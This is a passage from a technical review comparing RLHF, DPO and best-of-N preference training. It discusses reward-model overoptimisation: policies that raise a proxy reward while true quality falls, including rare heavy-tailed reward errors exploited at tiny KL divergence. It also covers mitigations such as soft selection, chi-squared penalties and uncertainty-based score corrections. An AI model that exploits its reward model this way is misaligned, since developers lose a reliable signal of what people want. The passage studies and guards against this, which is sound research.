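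The human-labelled summaries came from many different policies, so reward models might also help by making better use of varied data. To test this, Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset from the supervised model's own summaries, labelled by GPT-4o. Offline DPO reached 56.8%, online DPO 58.8%, and online DPO after offline DPO 65.2%. The team counts this against the explanation, because the reward model still helped. However, online DPO's lead over offline DPO from the same starting point shrank from 6.4 points to 2.0. Much of the original lead may therefore have come from training on the model's own summaries, regardless of who labelled them.

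They also doubt that fresh samples have any value of their own, since one could in theory compute the optimal policy from the reward model without sampling. But samples could still help an imperfect optimiser.

### Judging can be simpler than writing

Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation based on the generation–verification gap, meaning that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. In their maze example, a reward model only has to learn that a good path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, which can take just a few examples, whereas a policy has to learn which way to turn in every cell.

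This explains the results only if neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, as many experiments suggest they do. That condition is needed because each reward has a matching optimal policy, so there are as many candidate policies as candidate rewards. Suppose the true reward is one of 1,000 simple rules, and a reward network tends to fit those before more complicated ones. Each label can at best halve the number of candidates, so about ten labels could be enough to find the right rule. Reinforcement learning then returns the policy that is optimal for it. DPO could reach the same policy, but its training doesn't favour the 1,000 policies that match simple rules, because those policies aren't simple when written as token probabilities.

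Swamy and colleagues prove that offline training would give the same result as RLHF if developers could restrict it to policies that are optimal for simple rewards. They know of no practical way to impose that restriction except by training a reward model and then optimising a policy against it.

They used best-of-N to compare reward models of different sizes, to support their claim that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. A 1.4-billion-parameter reward model chose among a 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries about as well as a reward model of the policy's own size. Reward models larger than the policy did no better, while larger policies wrote better summaries. But a shortage of labels could also explain why larger reward models didn't help.

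If the explanation is right, the reward model's advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. The later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* tests this in two ways, one of which uses two-word summaries, which require almost no planning. On this task, online training after DPO raised the win rate from 21.9% to 23.2%, far less than the gain of nearly ten points on full summaries.

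The other task scored summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a hidden human-written one. An accurate judge would have to know the hidden text, and anyone who knew it could copy it. Offline DPO scored 0.354, a round of online DPO changed this to 0.352, and a second pass of offline DPO reached 0.358.

Both results fit the prediction, but they have other possible causes. When summaries are only two words long, 25 samples can't differ as much. No reward model can accurately predict overlap with a text it has no access to, so almost any theory would imply that a reward model is of little use in the ROUGE-L task. The offline pairs in that task were also the best and worst of 25 samples from the supervised model, which removed one of online training's usual advantages.

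Swamy and colleagues expect the reward model's advantage to grow in tasks that need longer planning, such as those given to AI agents, but they didn't test this. The advantage doesn't always appear in ordinary chat, since He and colleagues found offline training slightly better on human-labelled conversations.

### Why a policy has to look ahead

DPO also learns a reward, so it isn't obvious why its task should be harder. The difference is that a reward model scores a finished response, while a policy has to choose each token before the rest exists. For the tilted distribution, the probability of the next token is proportional to

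π_ref(token | text so far) · exp(q/β)

where q is the token's value. If the token ends the response, q is the reward r. Otherwise,

q = β · log( average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's ways of finishing the response )

For example, suppose an answer to an algebra problem can begin by guessing or by factorising, and the reference model does each half the time. It reaches the right answer 10% of the time after guessing and 50% of the time after factorising. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β is 0.5. The average of exp(r/β) is 1.64 after guessing and 4.19 after factorising, so the ideal policy starts by factorising 72% of the time.

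The reward model only has to recognise a right answer, but the policy also has to learn that factorising is the better opening, which depends on how well the reference model continues from each opening. If the reference model became better at guessing, the reward would stay the same but q would change.

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025), Shi, Zhou and colleagues conclude that a policy network is less likely than a reward model of the same size to be able to represent its target. This may be why small reward models often work well. They cite OpenAI's use of a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy.

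### When a network can't represent its target

Shi and colleagues worked out which method performs best with unlimited preference data and exact optimisation. Performance is the true average reward minus the KL penalty. In the table, "policy class" means all the policies a network can represent, and "reward class" means all the rewards the reward model can represent.

| Policy class includes the optimal policy | Reward class includes the true reward | Result |
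|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO are both optimal |
| No | Yes | RLHF finds the best available policy, and DPO can do worse, even online |
| Yes | No | DPO is optimal, and RLHF can do worse |
| No | No, but it matches the policies' implicit rewards | RLHF and offline DPO are equal, and online DPO can beat both |
| No | No, and one class is larger than the other | Either method can win |

One of their constructions shows how DPO can lose. Suppose responses A and B have a reward of 1, response C has a reward of 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of one third. The policy network is limited so that C's log probability ratio is always the average of A's and B's. If training makes A more likely than C, it therefore makes B less likely than C by the same factor. People like A and B equally, so the DPO loss is lowest when the policy stays the same as the reference model,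 which gives C a third of the time.

RLHF maximises the average reward, so it can give up B. With β = 0.1, the best policy within this limitation gives A almost every time and C only about once in 22,000 responses. Its average reward minus the KL penalty is 0.89, compared with 0.67 for DPO and 0.96 for the unrestricted optimum. Giving up B removes almost all variety from the responses, but this objective penalises that only slightly.

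If only the reward model has the limitation, the result reverses. The best-fitting reward model gives all three responses the same score, so RLHF leaves the reference model unchanged, while DPO finds the tilted distribution.

Shi and colleagues tested these cases with GPT-2-large, a 774-million-parameter model, and used an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and weakened the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF beat online DPO when only the policy was weak, and lost when only the reward model was weak. It also lost when both were weak, which they attribute to an especially poor reward model. These results match the theory, but online DPO apparently got its labels from the true reward. That would give it an advantage over RLHF with a weak reward model, and ordinary offline DPO doesn't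 have this advantage.

When neither network was weak, online DPO fell further behind RLHF with larger rewards. The theory predicts this too, because the online DPO loss is a worse approximation of RLHF's objective when rewards are large.

### How many labels each method needs

With limited labels, the methods can differ even if both networks can represent their targets. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compared them for simple models in which the reward is a weighted sum of d_R features and the policy's log probabilities depend on d_P features. With n preference pairs, and leaving out constants and factors for coverage, the loss in true reward due to limited data is about

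√(d_R/n) for RLHF, and d_P/(β·n) for DPO

Both methods also lose some reward because the KL penalty holds them back, and this loss can grow with β.

The comparison depends heavily on β. If the reward model and the policy each have 1,000 features and there are 10,000 pairs, RLHF's error is 0.32, while DPO's is 1 at β = 0.1 and 0.1 at β = 1. If β is set to √(d_P/n), which shrinks as data accumulate, DPO's error becomes √(d_P/n). The method with fewer features then needs fewer labels to reach the same error. For example, DPO needs four times as many labels as RLHF if the policy has four times as many features as the reward model.

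Shi and colleagues showed that a gap can exist even when the two models have the same number of features. In their example, each response has two tokens. The first token has d features, but only k of them directly affect its reward. The second token's reward depends on one feature of the finished response, and all d features of the first token influence that feature. A reward model gets this feature directly from the finished response, so it has only k unknown weights to learn. A policy chooses the first token before the second exists, so it has to learn how all d features affect what follows.

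Error here is the average squared difference between the true and predicted reward gaps on the training pairs. For DPO, the worst-case error is at least of order d/n. For a reward model trained with a penalty that favours few non-zero weights, it is at most of order √(k · log d / n). The next table uses d = 1,000 and k = 10, ignoring constants.

| Preference pairs | DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
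| 2,000 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 14,500 | 0.069 | 0.069 |
| 100,000 | 0.010 | 0.026 |

The stated rates favour the reward model only below about 14,500 pairs. Above that, they don't show that DPO is better, because they give a lower bound on DPO's error and an upper bound on the reward model's. Ordinary maximum likelihood, without the penalty on weights, also gives the reward model an error of at most order d/n, so with many labels the reward model's proven advantage disappears but doesn't reverse.

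A smaller reward error also doesn't translate directly into a better policy. Shi and colleagues' upper bound on RLHF's final loss shrinks only with the fourth root of k · log d / n. With the same numbers, and ignoring factors that depend on the data, this upper bound is below DPO's lower bound only up to about 2,400 pairs.

In the example, how the first token affects the second token's reward depends on the reference model and on a reward that the proof treats as known. A learner could therefore calculate this effect without any labels, by averaging over the reference model's continuations. Reinforcement learning estimates such effects by sampling, while DPO has to infer them from labelled pairs. This helps to resolve the original puzzle, because RLHF can replace some of the labels with computation even though it gets no more information about preferences.

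In an experiment with GPT-2-large, Shi and colleagues trained reward models and DPO policies on 1,000 to 9,000 response pairs from a safety dataset, labeled for which response was better and which was safer. On both labels, separate reward models learned more from small datasets than DPO's implicit rewards did. Neither this test nor the theory shows how large the difference is for current models. The theory also relies on a penalty for non-zero weights that standard reward models don't use, so in practice the advantage would have to come from networks' tendency to find simple functions.

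### How implicit rewards generalise

Swamy and colleagues couldn't rule out one more explanation, that reward models generalise better than policies. They cite a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, which found that DPO's implicit reward was less accurate than a standard reward model on unfamiliar data.

Their own test also found a difference on familiar data. They measured the probability that each model assigned to held-out human labels, where guessing would score 0.5:

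| Type of reward | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reward model | 0.593 | 0.610 |
| Implicit reward without a reference model | 0.567 | 0.598 |
| DPO's implicit reward | 0.526 | 0.545 |

Part of this difference may come from the training settings. The separate reward models were trained with ten times DPO's learning rate and half its batch size, so they had more opportunity to fit the data. This measure also penalises small reward gaps, even when a model ranks every pair correctly. Best-of-N avoids that problem because it uses only the ranking. With enough samples, it put the three types in the same order.

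Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, question whether the generation–verification gap is the cause. They prove that a policy's implicit reward can separate right answers from wrong ones by a margin δ while the policy's chance of producing a right answer rises by a factor of at most exp(δ/β) over the reference model's. Suppose the reference model produces a right answer once in a trillion attempts. With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, the policy's implicit reward could score every right answer above every wrong one, and the policy could still produce a right answer only once in about 45 million attempts.

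They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. After they trained Pythia-1B on pairs of valid and invalid routes, its implicit reward ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model, but the policy produced no valid routes.

This shows that a model can learn to judge without learning to write. It doesn't fully refute Swamy and colleagues' argument, because ranking pairs correctly is easier than matching the tilted distribution. A policy could rank routes correctly by making the end of the response less likely after an invalid route, without getting better at planning valid routes. But if a large gap between judging and writing always made implicit rewards less accurate, the separate reward model should have done better in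 this test.

Razin and colleagues instead blame the way implicit rewards depend on exact wording. They analysed one training step on a preference pair, assuming that only the network's last layer changes. For a separate reward model, the reward of some other response y changes in proportion to

h(y) · ( h(y_w) − h(y_l) )

where h is the hidden vector for a whole response. Hidden vectors tend to reflect meaning, so a paraphrase of the preferred response usually gains reward too.

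How training changes an implicit reward also depends on which tokens the responses share. Raising the probability of "I agree" can make "I concur" less likely, even though it means the same, because "agree" and "concur" compete for the position after "I". In the simplest case, where every response is a single token, the implicit reward's accuracy on unseen tokens provably stays at 50% throughout training.

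They then trained models to prefer four handwritten expressions of agreement to four of disagreement. Both types of reward ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, separate reward models were 100% accurate, but implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. This fits the explanation that paraphrases lose probability when the original wording gains it.

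Wording varies much more in real preference data, so the effect should be weaker there. Razin and colleagues trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. Separate reward models were usually more accurate than implicit rewards on ordinary test responses and on versions that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish. Implicit rewards did as well or better on mathematics and code, which were new subjects for both. When the researchers trained on mathematics instead, the separate reward models again did better on new wording but not on new subjects.

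Separate reward models also gave larger gaps between scores, relative to the scores' overall spread. This helps RLHF because policy gradients are small when rewards barely vary.

### When DPO should do better

DPO has the clearest advantage when the reward model is too weak for the task. Nika and colleagues found that if the reward model can't represent the true reward, RLHF has an extra error that more data won't remove. DPO's corresponding error is multiplied by β, so developers can reduce it by lowering β as they collect more labels. Shi and colleagues suggest that a weak reward model helps explain why DPO beat PPO in one of Rafailov and colleagues' original experiments, where the reward model started from GPT-2-large and trained for only three passes over its training data.

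DPO is also a sensible choice when judging a response is about as hard as writing it, as in the two-word and ROUGE-L tasks. A reward model then requires extra training but adds little accuracy. Plentiful labels also weaken the case for a reward model, as long as the policy network is large enough to represent the tilted distribution. If it isn't, more labels won't help DPO, because the example with responses A, B and C already assumes unlimited data.

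## When the reward model is wrong: how each method overoptimises

A reward model trained on limited labels overrates some responses, and selecting for high scores also selects for those mistakes. Under mild selection, the model's score (the proxy reward) usually rises along with how well the responses match what people want (the gold reward). Under stronger selection, the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward stalls or falls, which is called overoptimisation. Every method in this comparison can overoptimise, including DPO, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit.

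### Measuring overoptimisation with an artificial judge

Tracking the gold reward with human raters would take an enormous number of labels, because every policy produced during optimisation needs a reliable average. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. Gao and colleagues kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then used best-of-N and PPO to optimise a GPT-3 policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

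Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The average gain in gold reward followed one curve for each method:

best-of-N: d · (a − b·d)

PPO: d · (a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, a sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and b sets how soon overoptimisation cancels the rise. Larger proxies had a smaller b. More labels also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

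Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying different shapes, not by deriving them. The best-of-N formula has stronger support because they chose it after seeing results up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The PPO formula can't be exact near the start, where its slope is infinite.

Setting the derivatives to zero shows that best-of-N peaks at d = a/(2b) and PPO peaks where log d = a/b − 1. Best-of-N loses its whole gain at twice its peak distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. PPO loses its whole gain at e times its peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. PPO therefore declines more slowly relative to its own peak, but both curves eventually fall below the starting policy's score.

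These are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much less regular. In one example from the paper, a proxy with only 12 million parameters scores answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 responses, the one with the highest proxy score is "A sponge", which has a gold score of 0.48. Of 100, it is a rambling answer about tornadoes, with a much higher proxy score (0.90 instead of 0.23) but a gold score of −0.34. By N = 30,000, it is an answer about potholes with a gold score of 0.55.

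Random error alone can't explain the fall in average gold reward. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. On average, half of any increase in proxy reward is then real, so gold reward still rises without limit. For it to fall, the errors must get worse as selection gets stronger. Gao and colleagues think this happens mainly because optimisation moves responses away from the kind the proxy learned from. For instance, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy may reward length far beyond the point where it helps.

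### Best-of-N and PPO against the same proxy

PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to improve the gold reward and to overoptimise the reward model. Best-of-N's divergence grows with the logarithm of N, while PPO's grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty, so the tilted distribution wasn't the optimum of their training objective, and how far the policy moved from its starting point depended on when training stopped.

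PPO and best-of-N looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL divergence. PPO at first needed a larger increase in proxy reward to reach the same gold reward, but it then peaked at a higher gold reward than best-of-N. PPO is therefore the better choice for someone who cares only about the best achievable result, even though it looks worse on the KL plot.

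Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare how hard different methods have optimised. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases KL divergence without affecting either score. A small, well-aimed change can also transform its behaviour while adding little KL. So a method that drifts twice as far hasn't necessarily exploited the reward model twice as much. This doesn't undermine the comparisons at equal KL in earlier sections, which measure how efficiently a method uses its drift.

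In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty. A stronger penalty made the gold reward level off earlier. At any given KL divergence, it raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward, so its effect on the gold reward was like that of stopping training early. This counts against the view that the penalty protects against errors in the reward model, though they caution that the result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

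A larger policy didn't overoptimise sooner. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter policy and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly identical. The paper compares only these two sizes.

Collecting new labels partway through should help more than a penalty. Suppose developers retrain the reward model k times and the policy covers a distance of d/k in each round. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the PPO formula gives a total gain of

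d · (a − b·log d + b·log k)

Four rounds would multiply the gain by 2.4 at the distance where a single round peaks. Gao and colleagues didn't test this extrapolation, and it can't hold for arbitrarily many rounds.

### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in DPO as in RLHF, although DPO fits a policy directly to the labels and might be expected to show ordinary overfitting at worst. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, they trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method that stops increasing the margin between preferred and rejected summaries once it is large enough. They tried seven values of β for each method, and GPT-4 judged the results against the summaries in the dataset.

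For all three losses, the win rate rose with KL divergence, peaked and then declined. With a small β, the 6.9B models usually did best a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data, then got worse as training continued and KL divergence grew. The models had not yet seen any pair twice, so the decline can't come from memorising repeated examples.

IPO overoptimised less than the other two and drifted less at the same setting, as its finite margins would suggest. Model size mattered more here than in the PPO experiments. The 1B model drifted further and began to overoptimise almost immediately, while the 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. In DPO the policy and the implicit reward are the same network, so a small policy also means a poor reward, whereas Gao and colleagues could change the policy without changing the proxy reward model.

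These win rates rise and then fall, but they don't show whether DPO overoptimises in the way PPO does. The PPO formula fitted them well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, which is the shape of the best-of-N curve, fitted about equally well.

Length explains some of the exploitation. Implicit rewards tracked response length more closely in smaller models and in models kept closer to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with limited capacity relies on the simplest feature that predicts the labels. Yet adding a length correction to the loss didn't remove the hump, and it lowered the win rate when the KL divergence was small.

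They also give a reason not to worry about every fall in the probability of preferred responses. Developers often train the reference model on those same responses before DPO starts. If the reference model has learned their distribution well, the average log ratio on preferred responses is

average of log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) ≈ −KL(π_ref ‖ π)

This is zero at the start and negative for any other policy, so the average must fall if the policy changes at all. In the experiments, the win rate first rose as the average fell, then declined. Some loss of probability therefore accompanies improvement, and the harmful loss comes later.

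Rafailov and colleagues argue that DPO overoptimises because its loss leaves the policy underdetermined. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* adds a term to try to limit this by preserving the total probability of each pair's two responses, adjusted for length.

### How many labels a given amount of drift needs

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one, in which the achievable gain in gold reward grows like

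√( min( KL divergence, log of the number of comparisons ) )

The derivation uses a simplified model in which every response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation s. The policy depends on these rewards only through M comparisons. For a policy with KL divergence K, a standard inequality from information theory limits the average gain to K/t + t·s²/2 for every positive t. Choosing t to minimise this bound gives s·√(2K).

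The number of comparisons sets the other limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and they provide no basis for favouring a response that appears in none of them. On average, the policy therefore can't do better than the best of 2M random draws, which is worth at most about s·√(2·log(2M)). The limit is lower if only some of the responses are relevant to a given prompt.

Because of the logarithm, extra labels raise this limit slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations, or by 37%, and doubling the labels justifies only about 0.7 nats of additional drift. Real reward models generalise from one response to similar ones, but this calculation assumes that rewards are independent.

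Aouad and colleagues tested the part about labels. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and trained smaller Qwen3 models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they drew 8,192 responses from a fixed 4B policy. They applied best-of-N to these samples, and approximated the tilted distribution by weighting each sample in proportion to exp(r/β). For each method, they took the highest gold reward at any N or β and fitted it with a constant plus a multiple of √(log M). The table gives the share of the variation that the fit explains.

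| Proxy size | Labels | Best-of-N | Tilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Exact | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| 0.6B | Noisy | 95.1% | 94.7% |
| 1.7B | Exact | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| 1.7B | Noisy | 96.3% | 95.3% |
| 4B | Exact | 97.2% | 97.0% |

The noise reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy with exact labels, a formula in which the gain grows with √M explains only about 80% of the variation, and one in which it grows with M explains only 57%. It is harder to tell whether the gain grows with √(log M) or log M. For the smallest proxy, log M fit almost as well as √(log M) with exact labels and slightly better with noisy ones, and √(log M) was clearly better only for the larger proxies. The experiments also don't test how the gain depends on KL divergence. That relationship rests on the theory and on Gao and colleagues' earlier curves.

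The last two columns show that extra labels affect the peak gains of best-of-N and tilting similarly when both methods use the same samples without training, even though they aim at different distributions. This makes it more likely that the large differences between best-of-N and PPO in the 2022 experiments came from training, including the missing KL penalty, and not from a property of the tilted distribution.

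This evidence isn't conclusive. Each fit has its own constants, so both methods can fit well without reaching the same gold reward. Reweighting 8,192 samples also can't make any response more than 8,192 times as likely. A trained policy, which this study didn't include, can go much further, possibly into regions where the proxy's errors are far larger. Running PPO with a KL penalty against the same proxies would settle much of the question.

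The theory's ideal proxy scores each response at its expected gold reward given the labels, so a response the labels provide no information about gets an average score. For any policy that relies on those labels, average proxy reward then equals average gold reward. Further optimisation against this proxy may therefore stop raising average gold reward, but it can't lower it. The decline in gold reward seen in experiments must come from reward models that give high scores without enough evidence.

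### Rare, enormous errors

How well a KL limit protects against overoptimisation depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as the gold reward plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. They prove that, in this case, some policy has an arbitrarily high proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model, but a gold reward no better than the reference model's.

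The policy gets a high proxy reward by very occasionally producing a response with a huge reward-model error. For example, suppose one in t² of the reference model's responses has an error above t. A policy could raise that share to 5/t and otherwise match the reference model. The errors above t average 2t, so the policy gains about 10 points of proxy reward whatever t is.

| t | Reference responses with an error above t | Policy's responses with an error above t | Increase | KL divergence (nats) |
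|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20 | 500 times | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10⁸ | 1 in 2,000 | 50,000 times | 0.005 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹² | 1 in 200,000 | 5 million times | 0.00007 |

The KL divergence falls towards zero down the table because it depends only on the logarithm of the increase, weighted by a shrinking share. In the last row, the policy is practically indistinguishable from the reference model, and its apparent improvement comes entirely from one response in 200,000.

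If the reward is heavy-tailed, the tilted distribution does not exist, because its normalising constant Z is infinite for every β. A real language model has finitely many responses of a given length, so Z is finite in practice, but the most extreme errors can still dominate it.

A probability-ratio cap of 100 rules out all three policies in the table. A cap's bound on hidden harm also applies to the size of these errors, however heavy their tail.

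The protection depends on keeping the cap fixed. Kwa and colleagues also study a quantilizer that picks at random among responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the errors are independent of gold reward and have a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold without limit brings the average gold reward back to where it started. The next table compares the heavy-tailed error from the previous example with a light-tailed error. The gold reward and the light-tailed error each follow a standard bell curve.

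| Share of responses the quantilizer keeps | Gold reward, heavy-tailed error | Gold reward, light-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 17% | 0.84 | 1.05 |
| 8% | 0.66 | 1.31 |
| 1% | 0.20 | 1.88 |
| 0.01% | 0.02 | 2.80 |

When the reward model's errors are light-tailed, a response with a very high score is usually good but somewhat overrated. When the errors are heavy-tailed, a very high score almost always comes from a huge error, and the response is no better than average.

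Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores on text from a chat model looked roughly normal. The larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous but consistent with light tails. They also searched directly for token sequences that the 7B model scores too highly. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would be more than 13 nats from the reference model, because the sequence was so improbable under that model, and would gain only about 0.02 points of reward.

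Heavy tails therefore don't seem to explain the overoptimisation seen in chat models so far. Light tails don't guarantee safety either, because the theorem that gold reward keeps rising assumes that errors are independent of gold reward, which Kwa and colleagues doubt is true in practice. A related post, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, predicts that heavy tails will be more common when rewards depend on real-world outcomes. Limiting the reward to a fixed range removes the mathematical problem, but the reward model can still give a bad response the highest score.

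### Softer selection and a well-chosen N

The simplest remedy is to select less aggressively. Soft best-of-N draws N responses and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(r/β). As β approaches zero this becomes ordinary best-of-N, and as N grows it approaches the tilted distribution. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, prove that if all scores lie within a range of width R, its KL divergence from the reference model is at most the logarithm of

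N / (1 + (N − 1)·exp(−R/β))

This expression is also the method's probability-ratio cap. A response gains the most when it has the highest possible score and the other N − 1 samples all have the lowest. With R = 1 and β = 1, the cap is 2.7 at N = 100, compared with 100 for best-of-100, and it never exceeds e (about 2.72) however large N is.

Aminian and colleagues tested this on prompts designed to elicit unsafe answers, using a 1B policy and another language model as the judge. With a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-N got worse at large N, and softer selection reduced the decline. In their theory, too, softer selection helps only when the reward model is wrong, and with a perfect one it would only discard good samples.

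*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) shows that, if gold reward is bounded, the average gold reward from best-of-N either moves in only one direction as N grows or changes direction once. This makes N easier to choose, because a developer who finds a peak needn't look for a better one at larger N. The paper's HedgeTune algorithm finds the peak using a sample of responses that have both proxy and gold scores.

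A worked example shows what tuning can achieve. Let the proxy reward be evenly spread between 0 and 1. Gold reward equals proxy reward up to 0.9, then falls in a straight line to 0 at the top. The reference model's average gold reward is 0.45, and best-of-N's is

9·(1 − 0.9^N) / (N + 1)

The table compares each method at its best setting with the same method at a cap of 16.

| Method | Best setting | Gold reward at best setting | Gold reward at a cap of 16 |
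|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | q = 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Best-of-N | N = 4 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Tilted distribution | β = 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.44 |

The quantilizer wins when tuned because it gives the overrated top responses no more weight than the good ones just below them. It loses at a cap of 16 because all the responses it keeps are then overrated. Every method falls below the reference model at that cap, so the choice of cap matters far more here than the choice of method.

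Khalaf and colleagues ran a similar test on 60,000 real responses to one prompt, using gold scores they constructed to fall as the proxy score rises at the very top. Even when this affected only the top 5% of responses, soft best-of-N with a tuned β scored about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-N at the same N, from roughly N = 50 onwards. A developer using ordinary best-of-N could avoid some of that loss by drawing fewer samples. Khalaf and colleagues also trained small proxy models on labels with 25% noise, and tuning again found settings that avoided the decline. When a proxy conflicted with the gold reward throughout, the best setting was the one that reproduced the reference model.

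Another of their methods, best-of-Poisson, draws one sample plus a Poisson-distributed number of extra samples and returns the best. If scores are uniform, its KL divergence and that of the tilted distribution with the same average score differ by at most 0.007 nats. Developers could use it to see how RLHF's ideal policy would behave at several values of β without training anything. All of this tuning requires some gold scores, from people or a stronger, more expensive judge, and the right setting may change when the prompts do.

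### A penalty that notices rare, large changes

Huang and colleagues' rejection-sampling method from 2025, whose results don't degrade as N grows, in effect replaces KL divergence with chi-squared divergence:

χ² = average of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over responses y from π, minus 1

Chi-squared divergence uses the probability ratio without taking its logarithm, so a response that becomes a thousand times as likely gets a weight of a thousand. The three policies in the heavy-tailed example all have a chi-squared divergence of about 25, so a limit on it allows either all three or none.

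The divergence also connects directly to how accurate the reward model is on ordinary responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

average error on the policy's responses ≤ √( (1 + χ²) · mean squared error on the reference model's responses )

If the reward model's mean squared error under the reference policy is 0.01, a policy with a χ² divergence of 3 from the reference has an average error of at most 0.2. Limiting the KL divergence instead does not guarantee a similar bound.

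The ideal policy changes shape too. Maximising average reward minus (β/2)·χ² gives

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · max(0, r(x, y) − λ)/β

where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. The multiplier grows in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially, so a single wild score has much less influence. For the three responses with rewards 0, 1 and 2 and β = 1, the probabilities are 0.15, 0.39 and 0.46, compared with 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53 for the tilted distribution.

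*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) describes this approach, which Block helped develop, as too conservative in practice. The approach discourages all unusual responses equally, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them, so it loses some that really are better.

### Lowering scores the reward model can't support

Yu and colleagues instead correct the scores. Their method, called caution, trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses from the policy. The predictions tend to be poor on unfamiliar responses, so the method subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from each score before choosing the best of N. Training needs prompts and sampled responses but no new labels. The method is a practical step towards the ideal proxy in Aouad and colleagues' theory, which never gives a high score without evidence.

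They tested it with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and a public reward model on questions with checkable answers. They trained the extra network only on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), so MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning puzzles) test it on unfamiliar material. The table gives accuracy at the best N, then at N = 512.

| Score used to choose | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
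|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Prediction error only | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Both combined | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

At N = 512 on GSM8K, selecting by the combined score gives accuracy nearly ten points higher than selecting by the reward model alone, and most of the decline disappears. The choice of features affects the result. When Yu and colleagues took features from a random network, as is usual in work on exploration, accuracy at N = 512 was only 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the reward model's own features at the same strength.

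On the other two benchmarks, though, ignoring the reward model and choosing the response with the lowest prediction error worked best. That response is the most typical one, and when a question has a single right answer, the typical response may be right more often than a random one. So the experiment shows that avoiding unusual responses helps when the reward model is poor, but only the GSM8K results suggest that the reward model is still useful after the correction. Open-ended writing would be a harder test, because the most typical response is rarely the best.

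Caution changes the scores but not the sampling, so best-of-N keeps its cap of N. A policy trained against the corrected score would have no such cap. Training could push it towards responses that both networks misjudge, and thousands of gradient steps are a much stronger search than 512 samples from an unchanged model.

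## Direct comparisons under equal data, tuning and compute

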